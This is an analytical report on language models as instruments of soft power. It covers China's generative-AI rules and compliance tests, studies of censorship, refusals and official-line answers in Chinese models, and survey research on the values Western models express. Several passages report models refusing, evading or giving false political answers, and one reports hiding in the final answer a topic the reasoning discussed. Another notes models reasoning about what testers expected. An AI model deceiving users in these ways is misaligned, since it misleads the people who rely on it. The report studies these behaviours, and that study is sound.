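# Political values in language models as a form of soft power

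## What would it mean for a language model to carry soft power?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They produce text in reply to questions and instructions, including political and moral questions such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, whether Taiwan is a country, and where the limits of free speech lie. Their answers depend partly on who built the model, which documents it was trained on, and which laws it was built under. Officials, technologists and scholars therefore argue that a country spreads its outlook and gains influence when people abroad use its models, much as the United States did through film and television. They usually call this influence soft power, though the term has a more precise meaning than its everyday use suggests.

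### Nye's concept

The American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" around the end of the Cold War, while arguing against the then common view that the United States was in decline. Nye wrote in *Soft Power* (1990) that it is at work when "one country gets other countries to want what it wants". In his 2004 book, also titled *Soft Power*, he distinguished threatening people, paying them, and attracting them so that they come to want the same outcome. Threats and payments are hard power. He placed agenda-setting between payment and pure attraction, and counted it as soft power. Agenda-setting means arranging the choices on offer so that some preferences look too unrealistic to voice.

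In Joseph Nye's account, a country's soft power rests mainly on its culture, its political values and its foreign policy. Its culture contributes only if others find it attractive, and its foreign policy only if they see it as legitimate. Its political values contribute only if the government lives up to them at home and abroad, which is why racial segregation cost the United States support in Africa in the 1950s.

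Nye also distinguished between having a soft power resource and getting results from it. Polls can measure whether foreigners find a country attractive, but whether that attraction helps the country get what it wants has to be judged case by case. Popular products are weak evidence of either. Kim Jong Il reportedly liked pizza and American videos, but this had no effect on North Korea's nuclear programme, and Serbs who ate at McDonald's still supported Slobodan Milošević. In the 1990 article, Nye had made the same point about Japan, whose consumer goods were spreading without much of an appeal to wider values. He treated channels of communication differently, because a country that dominates them has more chances to get its messages across and to affect what others prefer.

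A language model is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a product and a channel. A programmer in Nairobi who uses a Chinese model to fix code is much like the owner of a Japanese car, but a student who asks the same model about the history of Tibet is more like someone watching foreign television.

Soft power also depends on credibility. Nye argued that when information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce, and people give it to sources they trust. Material that looks like propaganda may then damage the government behind it, as exaggerated claims about Iraq's weapons damaged Britain and the United States after 2003. Openness can have the opposite effect. In a story Nye retells from the film director Miloš Forman, Czechoslovakia's Communist government let in *Twelve Angry Men* because it showed American institutions in a harsh light, but Czech intellectuals concluded that a country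 able to make such a film about itself must be strong and free. If the same holds for chatbots, a model that freely criticises its own country's government could improve that country's standing more than a model that defends the government.

Propaganda is a technique that produces soft power only when its audience believes it. "Sharp power" is a later term for influence that works by manipulating or restricting the information that people in other countries receive. It can work even if nobody likes the state using it. If a model refuses to answer a question about the Tiananmen killings from a user abroad, that fits sharp power better than soft power, because the refusal does not attract the user to anything. But the two can be hard to separate, since an omission that the reader never notices also resembles agenda-setting, which Nye classed as soft power.

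A supplier has market power when its customers cannot easily switch. It can then raise the price, change the terms or cut off the service. In Nye's scheme this is payment or coercion, and it does not depend on the model having any political content.

### Where political values enter a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer adjusts during training. Political values can enter its answers at three points.

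In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights each time to improve the prediction. This can have political effects that nobody intended. If most of the documents about an event take one view of it, or if most are in English, the model will tend to reproduce the framing and assumptions most common in those documents. Removing documents also has an effect, since a model learns little about what its training text leaves out.

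In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to answer. Staff or contractors write example replies and rate competing ones, or another model rates them according to written rules. Further training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. At this stage, a developer can teach the model to decline certain questions, present several sides, or give an official position. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training on answers from someone else's model. Their own model may then pick up habits formed in another company and another country.

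The service filter is ordinary software around the model. It checks what the user types or what the model writes, and can block or delete it. Some filters remove an answer after part of it has appeared on the screen.

Pretraining and post-training both change a model's weights, so their effects remain when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run. The service filter stays on the provider's servers, so the same model can answer differently in its developer's app than on a university's own computers. Users abroad can reach a closed model only through a service the provider controls, so any filter the provider applies there affects them too.

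A 2023 Chinese rule, described in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, requires generated content to "uphold core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve. A company can pursue that aim through its choice of training documents, through post-training or through a filter, and the choice affects what foreigners receive. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further to produce a model with different political behaviour, though it is possible that no one will. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that a modifiable model can still carry the biases and restrictions of the place where it was made.

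### Five claims in one argument

As applied to political values, the claim that "AI models are an instrument of soft power" contains at least five propositions. Any of them can be false while the others are true.

1. Models from different countries have different political defaults. (A default is the answer or framing a model gives when the user has not asked for any particular viewpoint.) This fails if developers everywhere train on similar text and arrive at similar answers.
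2. The defaults survive when people abroad adopt the model. This fails if the political behaviour came from a service filter, or if a local company has trained it away.
3. People there use the model for matters on which the defaults bear. This fails if they mostly want code, translation and customer service.
4. Their views move. This fails if readers distrust the answer, forget it, or agreed with it already.
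5. The movement benefits the state of origin. This fails if the change in opinion concerns nothing that state wants, or if the local government can ignore opinion.

The same shift in public opinion can matter a great deal in one country and very little in another, as an example from Nye illustrates. In 2003, American policy was so unpopular in Turkey that the government could not let American troops cross the country, because the public and parliament had influence there. The United States obtained bases far more easily in authoritarian Uzbekistan.

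The claims also differ in how hard they are to test. Finding a model's defaults requires a set of questions and access to the model. Showing that a model changed people's views requires human participants and a comparison group, and tracing a benefit to a state requires evidence about decisions that governments seldom explain in full. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, but cautions that downloads alone do not amount to products or business use.

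A model can also produce soft power without most of this chain. A government whose companies give away a useful model may earn gratitude and a reputation for generosity, even if every user removes the model's politics or never asks it a political question. This influence comes from adoption and goodwill, and showing it requires different evidence from showing influence through embedded values. People who discuss AI and soft power often switch between the two kinds of influence.

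### Who makes the argument, and which version

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain and former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, described three kinds of influence in a single talk to Hollywood filmmakers. Gardels reports the talk in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, an article for the magazine *Noema*. Ng first made the embedded-values argument, saying that Hollywood's storytelling has been an important source of soft power and that a model's answer about Tiananmen will likewise reflect the values of the nation it came from. He then described market power, saying that if companies everywhere build their software on Chinese models, the United States loses some of its ability to shape the technology. Finally, he said Washington had hurt America's soft power, meaning goodwill, when it temporarily cut off foreign access to Fable 5,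 a model from the American company Anthropic, because governments saw that it could do so again.

The Hollywood comparison is weaker than it appears because it supports the claims that models differ and that people may encounter the differences, but only assumes that people will be persuaded by them. Film audiences also chose to watch American stories and often liked the country they saw in them, while an evasive answer about 1989 gives users little to like.

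Gardels cites the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who expects every culture to censor its models differently: criticism of the Party in China, sensitive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. Gardels concludes that Chinese open models spread because others can adapt them to local circumstances. This is in tension with Ng's first point, because the more users adapt a model to their own values, the fewer of China's values they import.

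The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the influence runs the other way. In *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, a 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he argues that even Chinese models "think like Westerners" because models learn mostly from Western writing. He also considers it highly likely that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. He argues that models absorb a sense of what counts as winning an argument or as a hard question, and that censoring a few topics sensitive in China doesn't change this. Over time, in his view, the models would nudge everyone who relies on them, including Chinese officials, in a Western and American direction. He calls this one of the largest soft-power victories in history.

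Cowen is talking about embedded values. If he is right, the usual worry about Chinese models starts from a false premise, because their defaults hardly differ from those of American models outside a few subjects. Some research supports him, since Chinese models given moral surveys have produced answers resembling those of Americans. But this does not establish the victory he claims. He gives no evidence that users' thinking has changed, and people can adopt a way of reasoning without sympathizing with the country it came from. Nye observed that Rwandans committed atrocities in T-shirts with American logos. A Chinese official could weigh evidence the way Cowen describes and use that skill to outmanoeuvre Washington.

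*AI Software is Soft Power*, a From the New World newsletter essay opposing the Biden administration's export restrictions, makes a similar leap. It treats models as tools with American values built in and compares them to the iPhone, which it says spread those values with every unit sold. On Nye's view of popular products, sales figures alone could not show that the iPhone spread American values.

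Policy analysts tend to use "soft power" in a more material sense. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the U.S. and Chinese governments' AI action plans in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. They find that both plans call for open models, and judge that such models are becoming a critical part of how each country wields soft power. The influence they have in mind is what China hopes to gain by spreading its technology and infrastructure. They recommend stronger support for American open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to adopt permissive licences, none of which is aimed at how a model answers political questions. In a 2025 expert survey for War on the Rocks, a foreign-policy magazine, Daniels had already described the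 release of open models as an overlooked Chinese soft-power strategy.

Chinese leaders have used Nye's term. Hu Jintao told the Communist Party in 2007 that China needed more soft power, though Nye (2013), in *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power*, doubted that Hu understood how to get it. Xi Jinping did not use the phrase when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, but much of his speech reads as a bid for goodwill. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for open source and sharing, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system and announced cooperation centers with regional bodies including the African Union and the Arab League. Nye's book treats training and exchanges as a main part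 of public diplomacy because they build relationships that last for years. A World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai was also founded at the conference, with 29 countries signing, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association.

Xi did address embedded values in one passage of the speech, saying that AI must not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape it. He presented this as protection for everyone, and it would apply equally to the Americanising effect that Cowen welcomes. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that the offer brings much independence, since countries that adopt Chinese models may still tie themselves to Chinese architecture and hardware requirements. He also sees a practical motive, because giving away weights shifts the cost of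 running the models to the countries that use them while China is short of computing power.

The American counterpart is an export programme under Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, which promotes exports of the whole American "technology stack", from chips to applications. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the White House called for leading open models founded on American values, but the export programme itself sells equipment and services. The administration now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in November 2026. Each had to offer a package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers, and the chosen companies get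 faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for single deals without the full stack, was to open on 30 November.

Subsidised finance and diplomatic salesmanship are closer to payment than to attraction on Nye's spectrum. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to run the scheme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would have made anyway. Demand from companies looked strong at first, and the news agency IANS, in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), reported three times as many applications as officials had expected. But Zweifel-Keegan cites reporting by *Politico* that many of the largest AI companies doubted the incentives would add much to foreign sales, and that executives feared the brief ban on foreign access to Anthropic's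 models had weakened the programme's pitch to buyers. The CEPA commentary says that in practice this pitch often amounts to the freedom to buy services from American companies on terms those companies set.

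## What does China require of its models, and how do they answer?

Chinese law sets political limits on what chatbots may generate, so if a model's country of origin shapes its politics anywhere, it should do so in China. The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven central government agencies issued it, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and it took effect on 15 August 2023.

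### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 requires upholding the core socialist values. The twelve values are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for individuals. A company would struggle to grade answers against this list, because a defender and a critic of Beijing's policy in Tibet could both appeal to harmony, freedom or the rule of law.

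The bans that follow in the same clause are easier to apply. They cover inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, inciting separatism, and undermining national unity and social stability. They also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Many countries restrict some of this material. But a ban on harming the nation's image can prohibit ordinary criticism of the government, and a ban on undermining national unity can apply to a plain statement that Taiwan governs itself.

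Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it.

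Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public is exempt. The Measures would therefore allow a Chinese developer to build a separate, uncensored model for export, although other Chinese laws would still apply. But developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI serve users in China and abroad, and training one model for everyone is cheaper than training two.

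The state leaves most enforcement to companies, as it does on social media. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a system in which companies police their own services under the supervision of the CAC, which can fine them or shut them down. They report that 238 generative AI services completed the filing process in 2024. During a CAC campaign between April and July 2025, officials reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies were blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Pan and Xu also write that the Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release, which overstates what Articles 2 and 17 require.

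### How the rule becomes a test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lets companies check whether they comply. Its appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. The first group is headed "Contains content that violates the socialist core values concept", and its eight items closely follow the bans in Article 4. None of the twelve values appears among these items, so for testing purposes a model upholds the core socialist values if it avoids the banned content.

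Each provider writes its own test questions, at least 50 for each of those eight risks, and updates them at least monthly. The standard sets three tests.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions across all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
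| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. A company therefore cannot pass with a service filter alone, and has a reason to put the political limits into the weights, which foreigners can download if the model is open. The question banks must also cover every language the service supports. The standard also applies to pretraining data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and it must filter everything it collects.

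The third test affects the kind of answer users get. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses all questions about China will fail. The simplest way to pass all three tests may be to train the model to give the official account of these subjects. This is an inference from the rules, and developers have not said they reason this way.

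The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the document as a recommended standard, although the introduction says the standard supports the filing process. CSET, which translated it, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing new models quickly.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu carried out the most careful comparison of refusals. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They put the questions to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model, and shuffled the order each time. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other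 five were American: two versions of Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", so the figures depend very little on anyone's political opinions. This method agreed with human and machine judgements more than 90 percent of the time.

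The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals. The difference in accuracy was less clear. Completely inaccurate answers, which missed the key parts of a correct one, made up 8 to 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers and 6 to 10 percent of the GPT models', so the ranges overlap. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Pan and Xu acknowledge that some errors may come from a lack of knowledge, since models often invent facts about subjects that rarely appear in their training data.

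Pan and Xu then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap. Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have removed many events. If that fully explained the gap, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. All the models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers might also have had weaker technology or different customers. To check this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government allows people to discuss, and confirmed that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information about them. The gap was much smaller on these questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general.

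The second test is stronger evidence against weak technology as an explanation than against censored training data, because censored data would also have gaps on sensitive subjects. The language comparison is better evidence against censored data, but it assumes that a model answering in English draws mainly on English documents, and models can carry what they learn from one language to another. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, and it refused least, but its academic origins might explain that equally well. Pan and Xu warn that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

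Refusals can also have nothing to do with Chinese politics. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to research on state media and language models, lists refusal rates of 22.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on its prompts. To separate political censorship from general caution, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China-critical claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the China-critical claims, at 83 percent against 70 percent.

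### Answers that follow the official line

Seven of the nine models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, and Chinese models have since changed. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the model evaluation company Vals AI, tested a much newer group with hundreds of open-ended questions in five language versions. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead.

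This is a move from hard censorship, where the model refuses to answer, to soft censorship, where it answers but omits information, deflects or substitutes the official position. Soft censorship is harder for users to notice. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, links it to the Party's long-standing policy of guiding public opinion, which aims to shape what people read as well as to remove what the Party does not want them to read.

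Yet Ozerov also found Chinese models that criticised Beijing freely. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes", adding that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Party narratives. An earlier audit, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), found similarly mixed results for DeepSeek, which favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

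Vals AI's measure, the "pro-China lean", runs from −1 to +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. A true statement can therefore raise the score if it matches Beijing's position. The measure shows how far a model's answers are from a liberal-democratic view of China, but it is a poor guide to their accuracy.

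American officials have used a narrower standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, named censorship among the risks in its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports CAISI's finding that these models echoed inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In a later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the average share of Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. This standard is more concrete than "pro-China", but the result depends on which statements count as talking points, and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China to export AI.

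In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. The company has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign models. Its own grading system classed only 17 to 41 percent of answers from six models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as balanced. The rest repeated the official line, evaded the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, roughly three times its rate in *Model Audit*, so refusal rates depend on the choice of questions as well as on the model.

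Mistral Small, a French model, gave balanced answers 92 percent of the time on the same benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70 percent of the time. Anthropic has no obvious reason to defend Beijing, so Claude's result suggests that an answer can fail to count as balanced for reasons other than Chinese propaganda. The gap between Claude and the best Chinese model is still large.

Aleph Alpha found that the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. In one exception, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description, then defended China's approach to the internet. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a paper from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, reported a similar effect. Some answers to its questions about human rights, opposition or surveillance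 used official Chinese phrases such as "non-interference in internal affairs". These cases may matter more for soft power than answers about Tiananmen, because a reader in Hungary or Kenya is more likely to ask about politics at home and less likely to expect a Chinese view in the reply.

Researchers can also look for soft censorship without deciding which political position is balanced. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. Twelve topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or no response. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.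 An evasive answer and a polite refusal may both leave out the topic's keywords, so this test cannot distinguish them. Some of the 72 would probably have counted as refusals in Pan and Xu's study.

Human reviewers also have trouble identifying evasion. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers classified 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion. As models refuse less, the political content of their answers becomes harder to measure reliably.

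### Language, setting and software

The same model can answer a foreigner differently from a Chinese user. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with only 7 percent of Party talking points in English, about a quarter of the rate in Chinese, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the difference was much larger in Chinese models. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models and also found that language changed the answers. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject.

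The language of a question can matter more than the model's country of origin. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked the French model Mistral Medium about camps in Xinjiang. It denied that they existed, or answered with a bare "no", 69 times out of 70 in Chinese, but never in French or English. He also tested a version of GLM, and classed 64 percent of its answers in Chinese and 47 percent in English as propaganda or refusals. These are one writer's tests and classifications, but the English figure is a reason not to assume that asking in English avoids the problem.

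In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders reported that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese on about 30 topics. It tested the public chatbots, whose filters may treat all languages alike, and this could explain some of the disagreement with other findings.

Models' answers also depend on the setting. Ozerov added a hidden instruction telling the model that a company was using it internally in a particular country. Naming the United States generally made Chinese models less favourable to Beijing, and naming mainland China made some models more favourable. Chinese models also typically leaned less towards China and refused less when he ran them as coding agents, inside software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. When he required yes-or-no answers, the results sometimes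 changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what a tester expected. A single score therefore describes a model's answers to only one way of asking. In routine work, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

Chinese services also filter conversations outside the model itself. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the web versions of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. They sent 80 sensitive queries in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeated each test five times, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. The services blocked some questions on arrival, some during web searches and some after the model had begun to answer.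 They blocked questions very consistently, but answers much less so. In some cases, nearly complete answers reached the user's computer but the service never displayed them.

This makes it risky to judge a model by its app, or even by its developer's paid service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that those from a copy of R1 running on Amazon's servers did not. Some of R1's censorship may therefore have come from DeepSeek's servers instead of the weights. By contrast, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently produced falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and they attribute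 these falsehoods to training.

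## Whose values do American and other Western models express?

Most tests of Chinese models use American or European models as the comparison, which can make the Western models look neutral. Researchers can avoid this by giving a model a questionnaire that thousands of people in different countries have already answered, and seeing whose answers are closest to the model's.

### Moral surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of this kind to cover both Chinese and American models. It tested ten from each country, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 from China and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 from the United States. Each model took two surveys 20 times. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, uses 36 statements to measure how much weight a person gives to care, equality, proportionality (reward according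 to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second consisted of 19 questions about how justifiable various actions are, from divorce and euthanasia to terrorism, taken from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of moral, social and political attitudes. The human answers came from about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,000 for the second, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

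To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how far two sets of ratings are high and low on the same items. Take an invented example with three statements rated from 1 to 5. A model gives 5, 2 and 2, an American gives 4, 3 and 2, and a Chinese respondent gives 3, 4 and 2. Each averages 3, so subtracting the average leaves (2, −1, −1) for the model, (1, 0, −1) for the American and (0, 1, −1) for the Chinese respondent. Without this step, someone who rates everything highly would look different for that reason alone. The next step is to multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the model and the American, this gives:

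(2×1 + (−1)×0 + (−1)×(−1)) / (√6 × √2) = 3 / 3.46 ≈ 0.87

For the model and the Chinese respondent, the top line is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so their similarity is 0. A score of 1 would mean the same pattern of ratings, and −1 the opposite pattern.

All 20 models answered both the World Values Survey questions and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than to American respondents. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

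The World Values Survey questions that contributed most to the gap included those on homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. The gap on the other survey came from care, which the models and Americans rated above every other concern and Chinese respondents rated as only average.

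These results support Cowen's view that Chinese models think like Westerners, but only on personal ethics. None of the 19 questions concerns one-party rule, Taiwan or press freedom. Haslett and colleagues chose them partly because some other parts of the survey, including questions about political regimes, lacked answers from Chinese respondents. The findings are compatible with the censorship that Pan and Xu measured, since a Chinese model can be as tolerant of divorce as an American one and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. A developer can also pass China's tests for subversion and separatism without changing a model's answers about sexual ethics.

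The results also do not show that the models' values are specifically American. The study compared only two nationalities, so a model that answered like a Swede would probably also have seemed closer to the Americans. Haslett and colleagues themselves describe the answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment as liberal. They suggest several causes: about half of the text on the web is in English, Chinese developers may have distilled American models, and post-training that stresses harmlessness may raise the ratings for care. They could not test these explanations because the companies do not disclose their training data.

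A similar skew appears when people ask for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) scored 840 answers by three American models to personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. On average, the advice was more individualist than local survey answers in nine of the ten countries covered, and the gap was largest in Nigeria. But the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show.

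Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, question how much such surveys can show. They asked 12 models ten survey questions and placed the answers on a widely used map of the world's cultures. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression, near Western countries. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the questions with different random seeds and differently worded instructions, the answers varied by more than the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries on the map. They conclude that the Western bias comes partly from the method, which uses ten questions in English and reduces the answers to two dimensions.

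This criticism weakens the evidence for fine distinctions between models more than the evidence for the overall skew. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise ratio compares the variation within a model with the spread between models, so it will be high whenever models resemble each other, even if the values they express are all far from those of Nigeria or China. Haslett and colleagues also found the skew with longer surveys and with questions in Chinese, although they did not test alternative wordings. The surveys together support a shared liberal tilt on personal morality, but their results are too unstable to show, for example, that one model is closer to Dutch values than another.

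### Political figures and issues

Country of origin makes more difference when the subject is openly political. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) prompted 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, they then gave each model its own description and had it classify the writer's opinion of the person. This is closer to ordinary use than a survey, because the researchers did not request an opinion in the first prompt.

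Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The contrast was sharpest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Each model graded its own descriptions of these figures, so some of the differences may come from how the models graded rather than what they wrote.

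Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers. A country whose companies export models may therefore export several competing outlooks.

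Comparing American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese mixes the effect of origin with that of language. Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the two in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* by asking two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues in both languages. Each country's models were more critical of the other country. Language had a slightly larger effect than origin overall, especially on Chinese issues, but origin mattered more on American issues. Llama 3.3, an American model, wrote entirely favourable texts about Chinese issues 7 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the figure rose from 11 to 30 percent.

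In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, five of them American, to assess the leaders of 197 countries. The models generally preferred democratic leaders in English, but were more favourable towards authoritarian ones in Mandarin. Ozerov found for Vals AI that American models also lean more towards China in Simplified Chinese. Together, these findings suggest that the political values a model expresses abroad depend on the language people use with it.

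### State media in the training data

One explanation for the effect of language is that governments that control the press also control much of the text that models learn from. *State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, supports this explanation with six linked studies.

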